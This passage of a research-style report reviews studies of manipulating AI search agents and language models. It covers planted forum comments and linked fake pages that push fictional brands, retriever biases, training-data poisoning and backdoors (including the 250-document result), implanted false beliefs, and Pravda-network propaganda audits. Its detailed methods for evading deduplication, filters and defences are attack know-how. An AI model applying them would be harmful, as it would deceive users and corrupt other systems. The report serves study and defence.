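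The commercial systems differed sharply in how often they cited user-generated content. It made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). For every topic, Gemini cited at least one such page for several questions. Forum comments may therefore be a poor way to influence OpenAI's system, but citations don't show which pages an agent read without citing. An operator could publish on ordinary websites instead, but nobody tested whether that would work better.

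In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a report on the first version of the study, Triedman said these systems "export their trust" to the volunteers who moderate Reddit and edit Wikipedia. Zhang pointed out that a moderator can hardly ban people from recommending a restaurant. A sentence planted by an agency may look exactly like one from a happy customer, and if the agency posts only one comment, there is no repetition to reveal it.

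### What more pages add

Chen and colleagues tested whether adding more planted sources makes an attack more effective, using Gemini 3 Flash and questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. When one planted source supported the target product, the model recommended it 39% of the time. Two sources of different kinds raised this to 55%, and three to 77%. Repeating one fake institution's page two or three times made almost no difference, although smaller models in other experiments responded strongly to exact copies.

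Luo and Chen also replaced real brands with a fictional one in some of ten real search results, then tested six open-weight models. The share of answers naming the fictional brand rose almost steadily with the number of doctored pages, and passed 50% for the most vulnerable models with as few as three. But each doctored page also removed a mention of a real brand, so weaker competition may explain part of the increase. Adding a promotional paragraph and leaving the real brands in place was less effective on average.

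A single planted page mattered mainly when it ranked first. It fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time at the top of the list, while the rate across the six models was 1% to 4% in any lower position. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position, but they tested it with three planted sources at once. Planting more pages could therefore help an operator simply by making it more likely that one ranks first.

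Ye and colleagues compared one page about a fictional product with six separately written pages and with a set in which an entry page linked to several supporting pages. The agents could run up to five searches and open up to five pages. Their first search always returned one planted result, so extra pages could help only through later searches or links. The table shows how often each agent recommended the product on two sets of questions.

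| Agent's model | Questions | One page | Six separate pages | Linked set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 35.9% | 39.1% | 67.2% |
| | 121 | 56.2% | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 40.6% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| | 121 | 52.9% | 58.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 64 | 39.1% | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| | 121 | 61.2% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

Six separate pages always led to more recommendations than one page did, but sometimes only slightly more. For GPT-5.1, the gain was two extra recommendations in 64 questions and six in 121. The study has no significance tests, and differences that small could be due to chance. The linked set did better than the separate pages in every row, and for GPT-5.1 the gain was large.

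It is less clear that the links were responsible. On the smaller set of questions, Claude never followed a link from one planted page to another, yet it recommended the product more often with the linked set. The entry page was also written differently from the others, which may explain Claude's result. Links did seem to make GPT-5.1 recommend the product more often. In a separate test that forced it to open the entry page first, adding links to that page raised the recommendation rate from 77% to 89% on one set of questions and from 70% to 93% on the other.

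GPT-5.1 also recommended the product more often when the linked set was larger, for 45% of the 64 questions with one supporting page, 50% with three and 67% with six. The larger sets probably also contained more kinds of page, such as reviews, news reports and forum threads, so the increase may come as much from variety as from the number of pages.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect of persuasiveness separately from volume. The simulated attacks always mixed 770 planted pages into about 72,000 real ones and varied only how the planted pages presented the same false claims about fictional brands. The simplest version stated the claim outright, the second worked it into an ordinary-looking guide or review, and the third surrounded it with invented evidence, such as ratings, certificates and user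 feedback.

Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions under each condition. In runs where the agent encountered a planted page about the fictional brand, it endorsed the brand 43% of the time with the plain claim, 48% with the disguised claim and 51% with the invented evidence, averaged across models. The agents' ability to recognise bad evidence, which another model graded from 0 to 2, fell much further, from an average of 1.02 to 0.33. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap".

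Models varied widely around those averages. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the fictional brand in 30% of exposed runs with the plain claim and 52% with the invented evidence, while Kimi-K3's rate fell from 38% to 36%. Still, the averages suggest that an operator can get some of the effect of widespread support without adding pages, by making each page look as if many people back its claim.

### Repeated names and the search step

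Repetition can also affect which pages a search system selects in the first place. Many systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and scores how well they match:

$$s(q, d) = \sum_i q_i d_i$$

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether repeating a name raises the score a retriever gives a passage. For each of 250 questions, they wrote two passages that contained the answer. One had two extra sentences that repeated the name from the question, and the other had two extra sentences that didn't mention it. The retrievers tended to score the repetitive passage higher.

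This preference was weaker than the retrievers' preferences for short passages, for exact matches to the wording of the question, and for answers near the beginning. Combined, though, the preferences outweighed whether a passage contained the answer. The researchers gave the retrievers a choice between a short passage that opened by repeating the name but didn't contain the answer and a longer one with the answer in the middle. All eight retrievers chose the short passage more than 90% of the time.

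This result is better evidence for keyword stuffing than for saturation, because the name was repeated within one passage rather than across 300 accounts. The repeated name was also always in the question. Repeating "Ostrelle" might therefore help a page rank when a shopper asks about Ostrelle, but the result doesn't show that it would help when a shopper asks for a good spray for sensitive skin. Commercial search engines also use many signals besides this score, including the website's reputation.

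### The models that resisted

Two of the largest comparisons give almost opposite answers about which models are safest. Luo and Chen tested 12 models, and Chen and colleagues tested 13. Both studies planted a fictional or promoted product in the top three search results. The table shows how often this fooled four of the models that both studies tested.

| Model | Luo and Chen | Chen and colleagues |
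|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in one study and the least resistant in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the fictional brand in half of its answers in one study. In the other, it never recommended the target, even when the researchers tried five other kinds of manipulation.

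The tests differed in ways that could explain this. Luo and Chen used real Chinese pages and changed only the brand name, and the model had to answer from the ten pages it was given. Chen and colleagues used English pages that a language model had written from scratch, and their agents could search again. Claude often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. It may have found nothing to flag in a real customer review with one name changed. Either way, a company can't safely call its model resistant based on one benchmark.

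Existing knowledge of a market helps models resist planted pages. In the Chinese test, models named the fictional brand in 82% of answers about dining and 57% of answers about skincare, but only 23% about phones and computers. Luo and Chen also asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages. The less the models agreed on which real brands to recommend in a category, the more often planted pages fooled them ($r = -0.65$). A small skincare brand like Ostrelle would be in one of the markets where models are easier to fool.

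Models that resist these attacks can also overlook or reject genuine products. Only 0.8% of the attacks in the English study succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini. The model ran few searches, and the researchers suspect that it relied mostly on its training data, which would also make it slow to recognize a good new product. In a side test about "skills", add-ons that a user installs in an AI agent, the same model accepted fabricated ones in 17 of 18 cases. Claude accepted none of them, but in ten tests without planted pages, it rejected the genuine agent program OpenClaw, or its add-ons, eight times.

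Once a product is on the shortlist, an attacker may not need a network of fake accounts to promote it. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a shortlist of products with documents about them, and rewrote one seller's page to promote a product that suited the customer badly. All the other documents stayed truthful. Even with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most resistant of the four models, the unsuitable product reached the top three in 73% of cases, compared with 5% when the seller's page was honest and in the same format. For Devstral Small 2, the figure rose from 13% to 91%.

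These models sometimes recommended the product even when they recognised its flaw. In a detailed check of one model, Gemma 4 31B, the product reached the top three in 93% of answers where the model missed the flaw and 59% of those where it recognised it. The test leaves out the step of getting onto the shortlist, which may be the hardest for an unknown brand.

### Blocking, screening and warning

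The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can write. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran Co-STORM. The average quality score for its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

The researchers distrust the score that makes this tradeoff look good. Another language model graded the reports, and they think it mostly rewarded GPT-4o mini's skill at combining its sources. The grader might not detect that a report on cancelling Comcast had lost the accounts of people who had tried it. The agent also didn't search for replacements for the blocked pages, and the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The paper's conclusion that blocking these sites makes reports worse is plausible, but it rests more on the researchers' judgment than on measurement.

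A milder version keeps user-written pages but lists them last. In Luo and Chen's test of six models, this lowered the share of fooled answers from 50.4% to 42.1% without removing any honest advice.

Screening the text of each page is difficult. Some older attacks produced garbled passages, which a filter can catch by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text. The Cornell team's planted sentences had slightly lower perplexity than real forum posts, so such a filter would tend to remove real posts and keep planted sentences. The team also calculated that using a language model to check every user-written result would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. That seems a modest increase, but they didn't measure how many planted sentences the check would catch.

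They also tried to detect manipulation in the finished reports. An attacked report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions in that topic resembled each other. This is a weak test, since two reports on the same question should be similar. A better baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. In practice, a defender wouldn't have a clean report to compare.

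Warning the model has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that a prompt telling agents to scrutinise and cross-check sources cut the attack's success rate from 17% to 6% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the September study, a warning reduced endorsements for most models. Kimi-K3 had the lowest rates, at 11% to 24% depending on how the planted pages presented the claim. But Luo and Chen's warning raised the share of answers in which the model was fooled, by 10.5 percentage points on average and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

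They suggest that the warning made models focus on a strange brand name they would otherwise have ignored. Another possible explanation is that their prompt told models to give weight to agreement between sources, and the three doctored pages agreed. The agents in the other two studies could also search for more evidence, while these models had only the ten pages. That difference might also explain why reasoning before answering made two models easier to fool in Luo and Chen's test but two others harder to fool in the September study. Bi and colleagues tested Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B in both set-ups and found fewer endorsements when the models could keep searching, with or without a warning. Further searching therefore helped those two models, but the result doesn't show that warnings or reasoning backfire without it.

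Search agents don't always check claims, even when they can. Bi and colleagues counted how often an agent both looked for and found independent evidence about the fictional brand. This happened in about 2% of exposed runs without the warning and 17% with it. The warning also increased the average number of searches and page visits by 1.8 per question and made the answers slightly less useful.

In Wen and colleagues' shortlist test, models shortlisted the unsuitable product less often when they had to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. Its appearances in the top three fell from 78% to 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 91% to 73% for Devstral. Asking only for reasons and citations made the product appear there more often for both models. Telling models to ignore instructions hidden in the pages had little effect, because most of the rewritten pages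 relied on misleading evidence instead.

Luo and Chen also tested two filters that remove brands from the finished answer. One allowed only brands that the model could name without searching. It removed the fictional brand in 95% of cases, but it also removed 68% of the legitimate recommendations and would shut out almost any new company. The other allowed only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten retrieved pages. It removed the fictional brand in 90% of cases, along with 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Because the attack had altered only three pages, a threshold of four was bound to stop most of it, and a campaign that reached a fourth page could pass this filter.

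## Repeated associations in training data

Warnings and page filters can only affect text that a model reads while it answers. If a developer trained the model on the same planted posts months earlier, the model could praise Ostrelle even with search turned off, and readers would have no cited page to trace the praise to.

### How counts become probabilities

Imagine that the training data contain 100 texts in which a brand name follows the words "the best spray for sensitive skin is". Forty name brand A and 60 name brand B. If the model gives A the probability $p$ and B the remaining $1-p$, these texts add the following amount to the sum that training tries to minimise:

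$$L(p) = -40\log p - 60\log(1-p)$$

The training loss, $-40\ln p - 60\ln(1-p)$, is smallest where $40/p = 60/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.4$. The loss is 67.3 there and 105.5 at $p = 0.8$. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in its data.

Now an agency plants 200 texts that name A. A appears in 240 of 300 texts, so the best value of $p$ rises from 40% to 80%. More generally, if $a$ of $n$ texts name a brand and an agency adds $m$ more, the brand's share becomes

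$$\frac{a+m}{n+m}$$

The effect of planted texts depends heavily on $n$. If 4,000 texts named A and 6,000 named B, the same 200 planted texts would raise A's share only to 41.2%, and raising it to 80% would take 20,000 planted texts. The formula doesn't include unrelated text, so a campaign's percentage of the whole dataset is a poor guide to its influence on a question that few people write about.

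A moderate change in probability can also reverse an answer. Suppose a chatbot is choosing between A and B and always picks the likeliest next word. If the probability of A rose from 40% to just over 50%, the chatbot would switch from naming B every time to naming A every time. Chatbots usually add some randomness, but their answers can still look more unanimous than their training data.

Real models follow the formula only loosely. Their predictions depend on context, so 200 forum posts may teach a model what people write on forums without much effect on how it answers as an assistant.

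Research from 2024 and 2025 supports the basic idea. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training data of OLMo, an open language model, with how well the model recalled them at six points in its training. Frequency strongly predicted recall. The relationship was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If brands follow this pattern, an obscure brand would gain far more from a few hundred posts than a famous one would.

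How often two names appear together seems to matter more than how often either appears alone. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how simply a model's internal representations linked pairs such as a company and its chief executive. This score correlated at 0.82 with the number of joint appearances, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the separate counts. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer joint appearances to form simple links than one with 1 billion, but three models are too few to settle the effect of size.

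*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang and Li, 2024) found that models tend to learn which words go together instead of the fact that connects them. Knowing which words go together is enough for simple questions but transfers poorly to reasoning. A model trained on the Ostrelle slogan might complete it and still leave the spray out when someone asks for a skincare routine.

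### What duplicate removal and filters catch

Developers can easily remove exact copies before training. For near-copies, a common method breaks each page into short runs of words and compares the two sets, $S$ and $T$:

$$J(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

The sentences "Ostrelle is the best for sensitive skin" and "For sensitive skin nothing beats Ostrelle" make the same claim but share only one run of three words, "for sensitive skin". The first contains five such runs and the second contains four, which makes eight distinct runs and a similarity of one in eight, or 0.125. A filter that removes pages with a similarity above 0.8 would keep both. The table applies this to brand A, assuming the filter catches every copied page but no reworded ones.

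| What the agency plants | Planted texts left | Brand A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 identical pages | 1 | 40.6% |
| 200 reworded pages | 200 | 80% |
| The same comment under 200 different articles | 200 | 80% |

The identical comments in the last row get through because the filter compares whole pages, and the articles above the comments differ. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter on simulated comments and found that it made no difference to how many survived. A filter that compares paragraphs would catch the repeated comment, but not the reworded versions.

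Graf and colleagues also followed planted comments through the other steps. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with their own in a private copy. They then ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
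| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.13%. The paper compares this with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison overstates the danger, because an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that has comments. That would take about 68 million comments for a monthly release of about two billion pages.

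An agency would care more about the comments it manages to post. If we leave out the first step, about 4% survive, or 12 of Ostrelle's 300. Even this may be too high, because in a larger count of pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account, and some sites block bots in ways that aren't visible in a saved page.

But the filters also remove genuine comments, so they make the campaign less efficient without doing much to correct the false majority. Of the extracted comments, 7.2% of the original ones survived, compared with 5.5% of the planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. If all the texts about brands A and B were comments and survived at those two rates, A's share would fall only from 80% to 76%.

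Whether a comment survives the filters depends mostly on the page it appears on, so its wording has little effect. When the researchers had a language model revise its comments over several rounds to get past the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which removes obvious attacks much more reliably than plausible opinions. In a test of this step, 65% of planted claims that one brand was better than another survived, compared with 1% of planted gibberish.

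Openly paid advertising was less successful than covert comments at getting into Common Crawl's archived pages. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in those pages, but none contained a text advert. Ad networks fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

A developer can also filter by source or subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports extra filtering of Russian-language data. One reason was the Pravda network, which had more than 190 sites when the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024. Another was Russia's law against "LGBT propaganda", which suppresses other views and so leaves one-sided text on that subject. A search for duplicates would not reveal the apparent consensus this law creates, because it comes from missing texts.

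### Propaganda in a public web archive

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for several known propaganda operations. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages.

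Forty thousand pages would make up only 0.002% of one monthly release. But the frequency argument concerns their share of the text on a particular claim. That share could be large for some narrow claim about Ukraine, but the audit didn't measure it. DFRLab's statement that the pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers is a prediction rather than a finding.

A page in the archive does not necessarily reach a model. DFRLab tested this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and checking whether it could continue word for word. Meta released the model in July 2024, with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. It was about two generations behind the leading models at the time of the audit, and too old to have been trained on most of Pravda's output. Results for other operations were mixed.

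| Operation | In Common Crawl | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| RT, the Russian state broadcaster: an article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation: its site Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages | No trace found |
| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms: news articles | Empty pages | No trace found |
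| Glassbridge: paid press releases | Readable text | One almost word for word |

Like the adverts, Glassbridge's articles failed because their text appears only after a browser runs a script. Its press releases did not have this problem. The model also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from releases that companies had paid to circulate, so ordinary commercial promotion can end up in a model's weights.

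The RT result shows that the model had memorised an article, but not that it treated the article's claims as true. DFRLab attributes the memorisation to the 17 archived copies. However, other websites may have reprinted the article, and the audit did not compare it with ordinary news articles archived equally often.

Doppelgänger's apparent failure is just as hard to interpret. A model can absorb an association from thousands of differently worded pages without being able to recite any of them. The test would detect a widely copied article but could easily miss a keyword saturation attack, in which only the association is repeated from page to page.

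### The 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared, and behave normally otherwise. DFRLab cites the result to support its warning, but its summary, that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise the answers of very large models, is broader than what the experiment showed.

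Researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

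The researchers also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that behaviour, so DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model is too strong. In another experiment, examples planted in a later stage of training made models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The researchers did not test beliefs, brand preferences or statements about public opinion, or check whether behaviour planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that produce an assistant.

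Surprisingly, the number of documents needed didn't grow with the dataset. The frequency formula may explain why. If almost nothing else in the data contains the trigger, $n$ is close to zero, and the planted documents are nearly the only examples of what follows it. The 250 figure might apply better to data voids than to popular subjects, but nobody has shown that it applies to opinions at all.

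### From planted text to a preferred brand

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted invented conversations in the training data of language models. Some conversations favoured one of two competing brands, such as HP over Epson, and others gave a wrong answer to a factual comparison. The planted text for each type of attack made up 0.1% of the training data. Models with up to 7 billion parameters still leaned towards the planted answers after the researchers had turned them into chatbots.

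In that experiment, one token in a thousand came to 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text. The researchers also reported that 0.001% was enough, but only to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They did not test brand preferences at that rate.

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of repeated associations using three pairs of well-known companies (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna). They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to two sentences that differed only in which company they favoured. The table shows how often the largest model preferred the company favoured in the planted text, as a share of all comparisons.

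| Planted share of training tokens | After initial training | After training as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The first small amount of planted text had the largest effect, and increasing the amount from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing. Training the models to act as assistants removed most of the effect. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, but the largest kept less than 15%. The planted text imitated a conversation, with labels for the user and the assistant. Text without these labels, which is closer to an ordinary forum post, had no measurable effect on the largest model after assistant training.

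These results also show why the 250-document figure shouldn't be applied to opinions. At the lowest rate, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Those documents reliably made models produce gibberish, but the planted tokens shifted a brand preference by 11 percentage points, and by only 2 in the finished assistant. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ.

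It's harder to explain why the preferences lasted in Zhang and colleagues' larger models. The two teams used different data for assistant training, which may matter more than model size. The later study's trend is good news if it continues, but its largest model is tiny by current standards. All three pairs also consist of famous companies, and an unknown brand with no competing text might do better.

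Evidence from medicine points to a small but real effect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 study in which Alber and colleagues altered a training dataset so that 0.001% of it was false medical text. Harmful answers to probing questions rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard tests stayed the same, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change. Alber and colleagues could catch most of the harmful answers by checking them against a database of medical knowledge, but there is no comparable database of which spray people prefer.

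### Implanting beliefs on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes plant false beliefs in language models to learn how to control the models' knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant, on each of 24 false claims. For each claim, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

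One claim was that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the wrong temperature in related tasks and tended to defend its false beliefs over four rounds of argument. Telling it that its training had included something false made little difference. A reasoning model trained on the same claim recalled the usual advice of 350°F, considered it, and decided on 450°F.

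False claims learned in training were robust when they were plausible, as with invented news events, but fragile when they contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe in a different law of gravity used it to solve problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A false claim that a product is "best for sensitive skin" is highly plausible, so a model would have little reason to reject it.

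Models carried a belief over to related tasks better when they were trained on many kinds of document than when they were trained on paraphrases of one description. This fits Zhang and Li's finding that repeated word pairs produce shallow knowledge, and suggests that 300 posts repeating a slogan would be less effective than 300 documents that each took the claim for granted in a different way.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared training a model on 10,000 documents per false fact with stating the fact in the prompt. The beliefs from training held up better under push-back over several turns of conversation. It may likewise be harder to argue a model out of a false claim it learned in training than one it read on a retrieved page, though a retrieved page differs from an instruction in a prompt.

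All these experiments give the planted text a very large advantage. In Slocum and colleagues' main experiment, half of the training material supported the false claim, and the model had no later training that could have weakened the belief. The experiments show how firmly a model can hold a planted belief, but they provide little evidence about how likely 12 surviving comments would be to create one. The beliefs were also about facts, such as oven temperatures, rather than how many people hold an opinion.

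### State media as a large natural case

Governments have repeated their messages online for years on a large scale. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a training dataset whose creators had already removed duplicates. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state's articles, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

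Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were spread across the web, where the same text could appear to come from many independent sources. Duplicate removal had not caught them, presumably because each page surrounded the shared passages with different text.

The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an old model with little Chinese in its original training data, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. If the extra training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%. After 64,000 articles, the model said China was a democracy and not an autocracy, while the original model had called it autocratic.

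This is closer to opinion than anything in the 250-document study, and the effect persisted after a round of assistant training in English. But some of the effect came from simply adding Chinese text, since random Chinese web pages also made the answers somewhat more favourable. Other state-controlled news had a larger effect than those pages, and scripted news had the largest. The extra articles were added in a concentrated batch at the end of training, whereas a commercial developer would mix them with everything else.

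The influence was weaker in languages that share few characters with Chinese, which again suggests that the amount of competing text matters. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A campaign in such a language has far fewer independent texts to outnumber than one in English.

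## Audits of chatbots for flooded political claims

The Pravda network spreads Russian state messages abroad through websites that look unrelated. It is the most studied attempt to flood the web with text meant for machines. Auditors who ask chatbots about claims like the network's have reported failure rates from 5% to 71%. Differences in how they chose and worded their questions and scored the answers probably explain much of that range.

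### Millions of articles, few readers

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites in dozens of languages. About 70 target European countries, 40 publish in Russian under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions, and a few cover a single theme, such as NATO or Donald Trump. The sites produce no original reporting and copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

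The American Sunlight Project counted an average of 20,273 new articles every 48 hours and estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million a year. Very few people read them. The network's main English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian broadcaster RT, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

VIGINUM traced the Pravda network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and found that the network uses search optimisation to make its pages more visible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes cite the network's sites, which may make search engines treat those sites as more reputable.

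NewsGuard wrote that it had "confirmed" that the network targets chatbots instead of human readers, but its evidence is circumstantial: a huge output, a tiny audience and search optimisation. A network that tried and failed to attract human readers would look much the same, as would one run by a contractor who needed to impress a client with the volume of its output.

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who produces propaganda in Moscow, has stated the intent most directly. In January 2025, he told a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard doesn't report that he runs it. He also exaggerates. According to UTS, he boasted that his websites had "infected" about 35% of the world's AI, a figure with no clear meaning.

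### Two audits, seven weeks apart

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chose 15 false claims the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways. One question was neutral, one was worded as if the claim were true, and one was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

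*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots with 13 yes-or-no questions. Five questions reused NewsGuard's claims. Three covered stories that news organisations had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five matched obscure details in Pravda articles, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

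| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Wording | One-third neutral, two-thirds leading or hostile | All yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 (each question eight times per chatbot) |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
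| Answers that linked to a Pravda page | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits found fairly similar shares of answers with a Pravda link, but their repetition rates, which measure how often chatbots endorse the claims, differ more than sixfold.

Neither audit supports NewsGuard's statement that the network's 3.6 million articles are "now incorporated" in the outputs of Western AI systems. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested cited 92 articles from the network.

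Most of the false answers didn't link to the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no Pravda link, although two of the chatbots never show sources. In the later audit, 17 of the 21 had none, and 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which never linked to Pravda. A false answer is therefore weak evidence that the network caused it. The network copies its claims from other sources, where a chatbot can also find them.

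### What could explain the gap

Question wording is one possible explanation for the difference between the two audits' results. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots described a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for its three kinds of question. It asked 150 neutral questions and got 151 false answers across all three kinds, so the totals alone are consistent with almost any failure rate on the neutral questions.

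A third audit gives an idea of the size of this effect. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Sources tied to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones, which demanded material for a fixed opinion. If wording affected NewsGuard's chatbots in the same proportions, its rate for neutral questions would have been about

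$$33.6\% \times \frac{11}{(11+18+24)/3} \approx 21\%$$

This estimate is rough because ISD counted sources and NewsGuard counted false claims. But 21% is still four times the rate Alyukov and colleagues found, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The scoring rules also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated a claim and merely urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They found 20 answers that linked to Pravda and called the claim unverified or described "conflicting reports". Counting all 20 as failures would raise their rate from 5% to about 10%. The rate could be higher still, because they didn't publish a similar breakdown for answers without Pravda links.

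Both rules are defensible, but they measure different harms. An answer that presents a Pravda article and a Reuters article as "conflicting reports" makes an invented story look like one side of a real dispute, even though it doesn't endorse the story. A flood of pages can have this effect without creating an apparent consensus.

The choice of claims also affects the results. The three questions about widely debunked stories never produced a Pravda link. Excluding them raises the share of answers with a link from 8.2% to 10.6%, close to NewsGuard's 12.4%. The choice of chatbots may matter as much, but NewsGuard withheld its results for individual chatbots, so nobody can compare the two teams' results for the four chatbots they both tested.

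Finally, NewsGuard's report may have changed the chatbots' answers. Alyukov and colleagues used five of its questions about seven weeks after it came out, when journalists had written about it. Chatbots may have retrieved that coverage, as they apparently did after the exposure of the Apollo-9 wristband. When a UTS researcher tried two of the same claims later in 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers.

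### Grooming, data voids or both

All 34 Pravda links appeared in answers to questions about obscure claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the flood had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because little else was available on these claims, a situation known as a data void.

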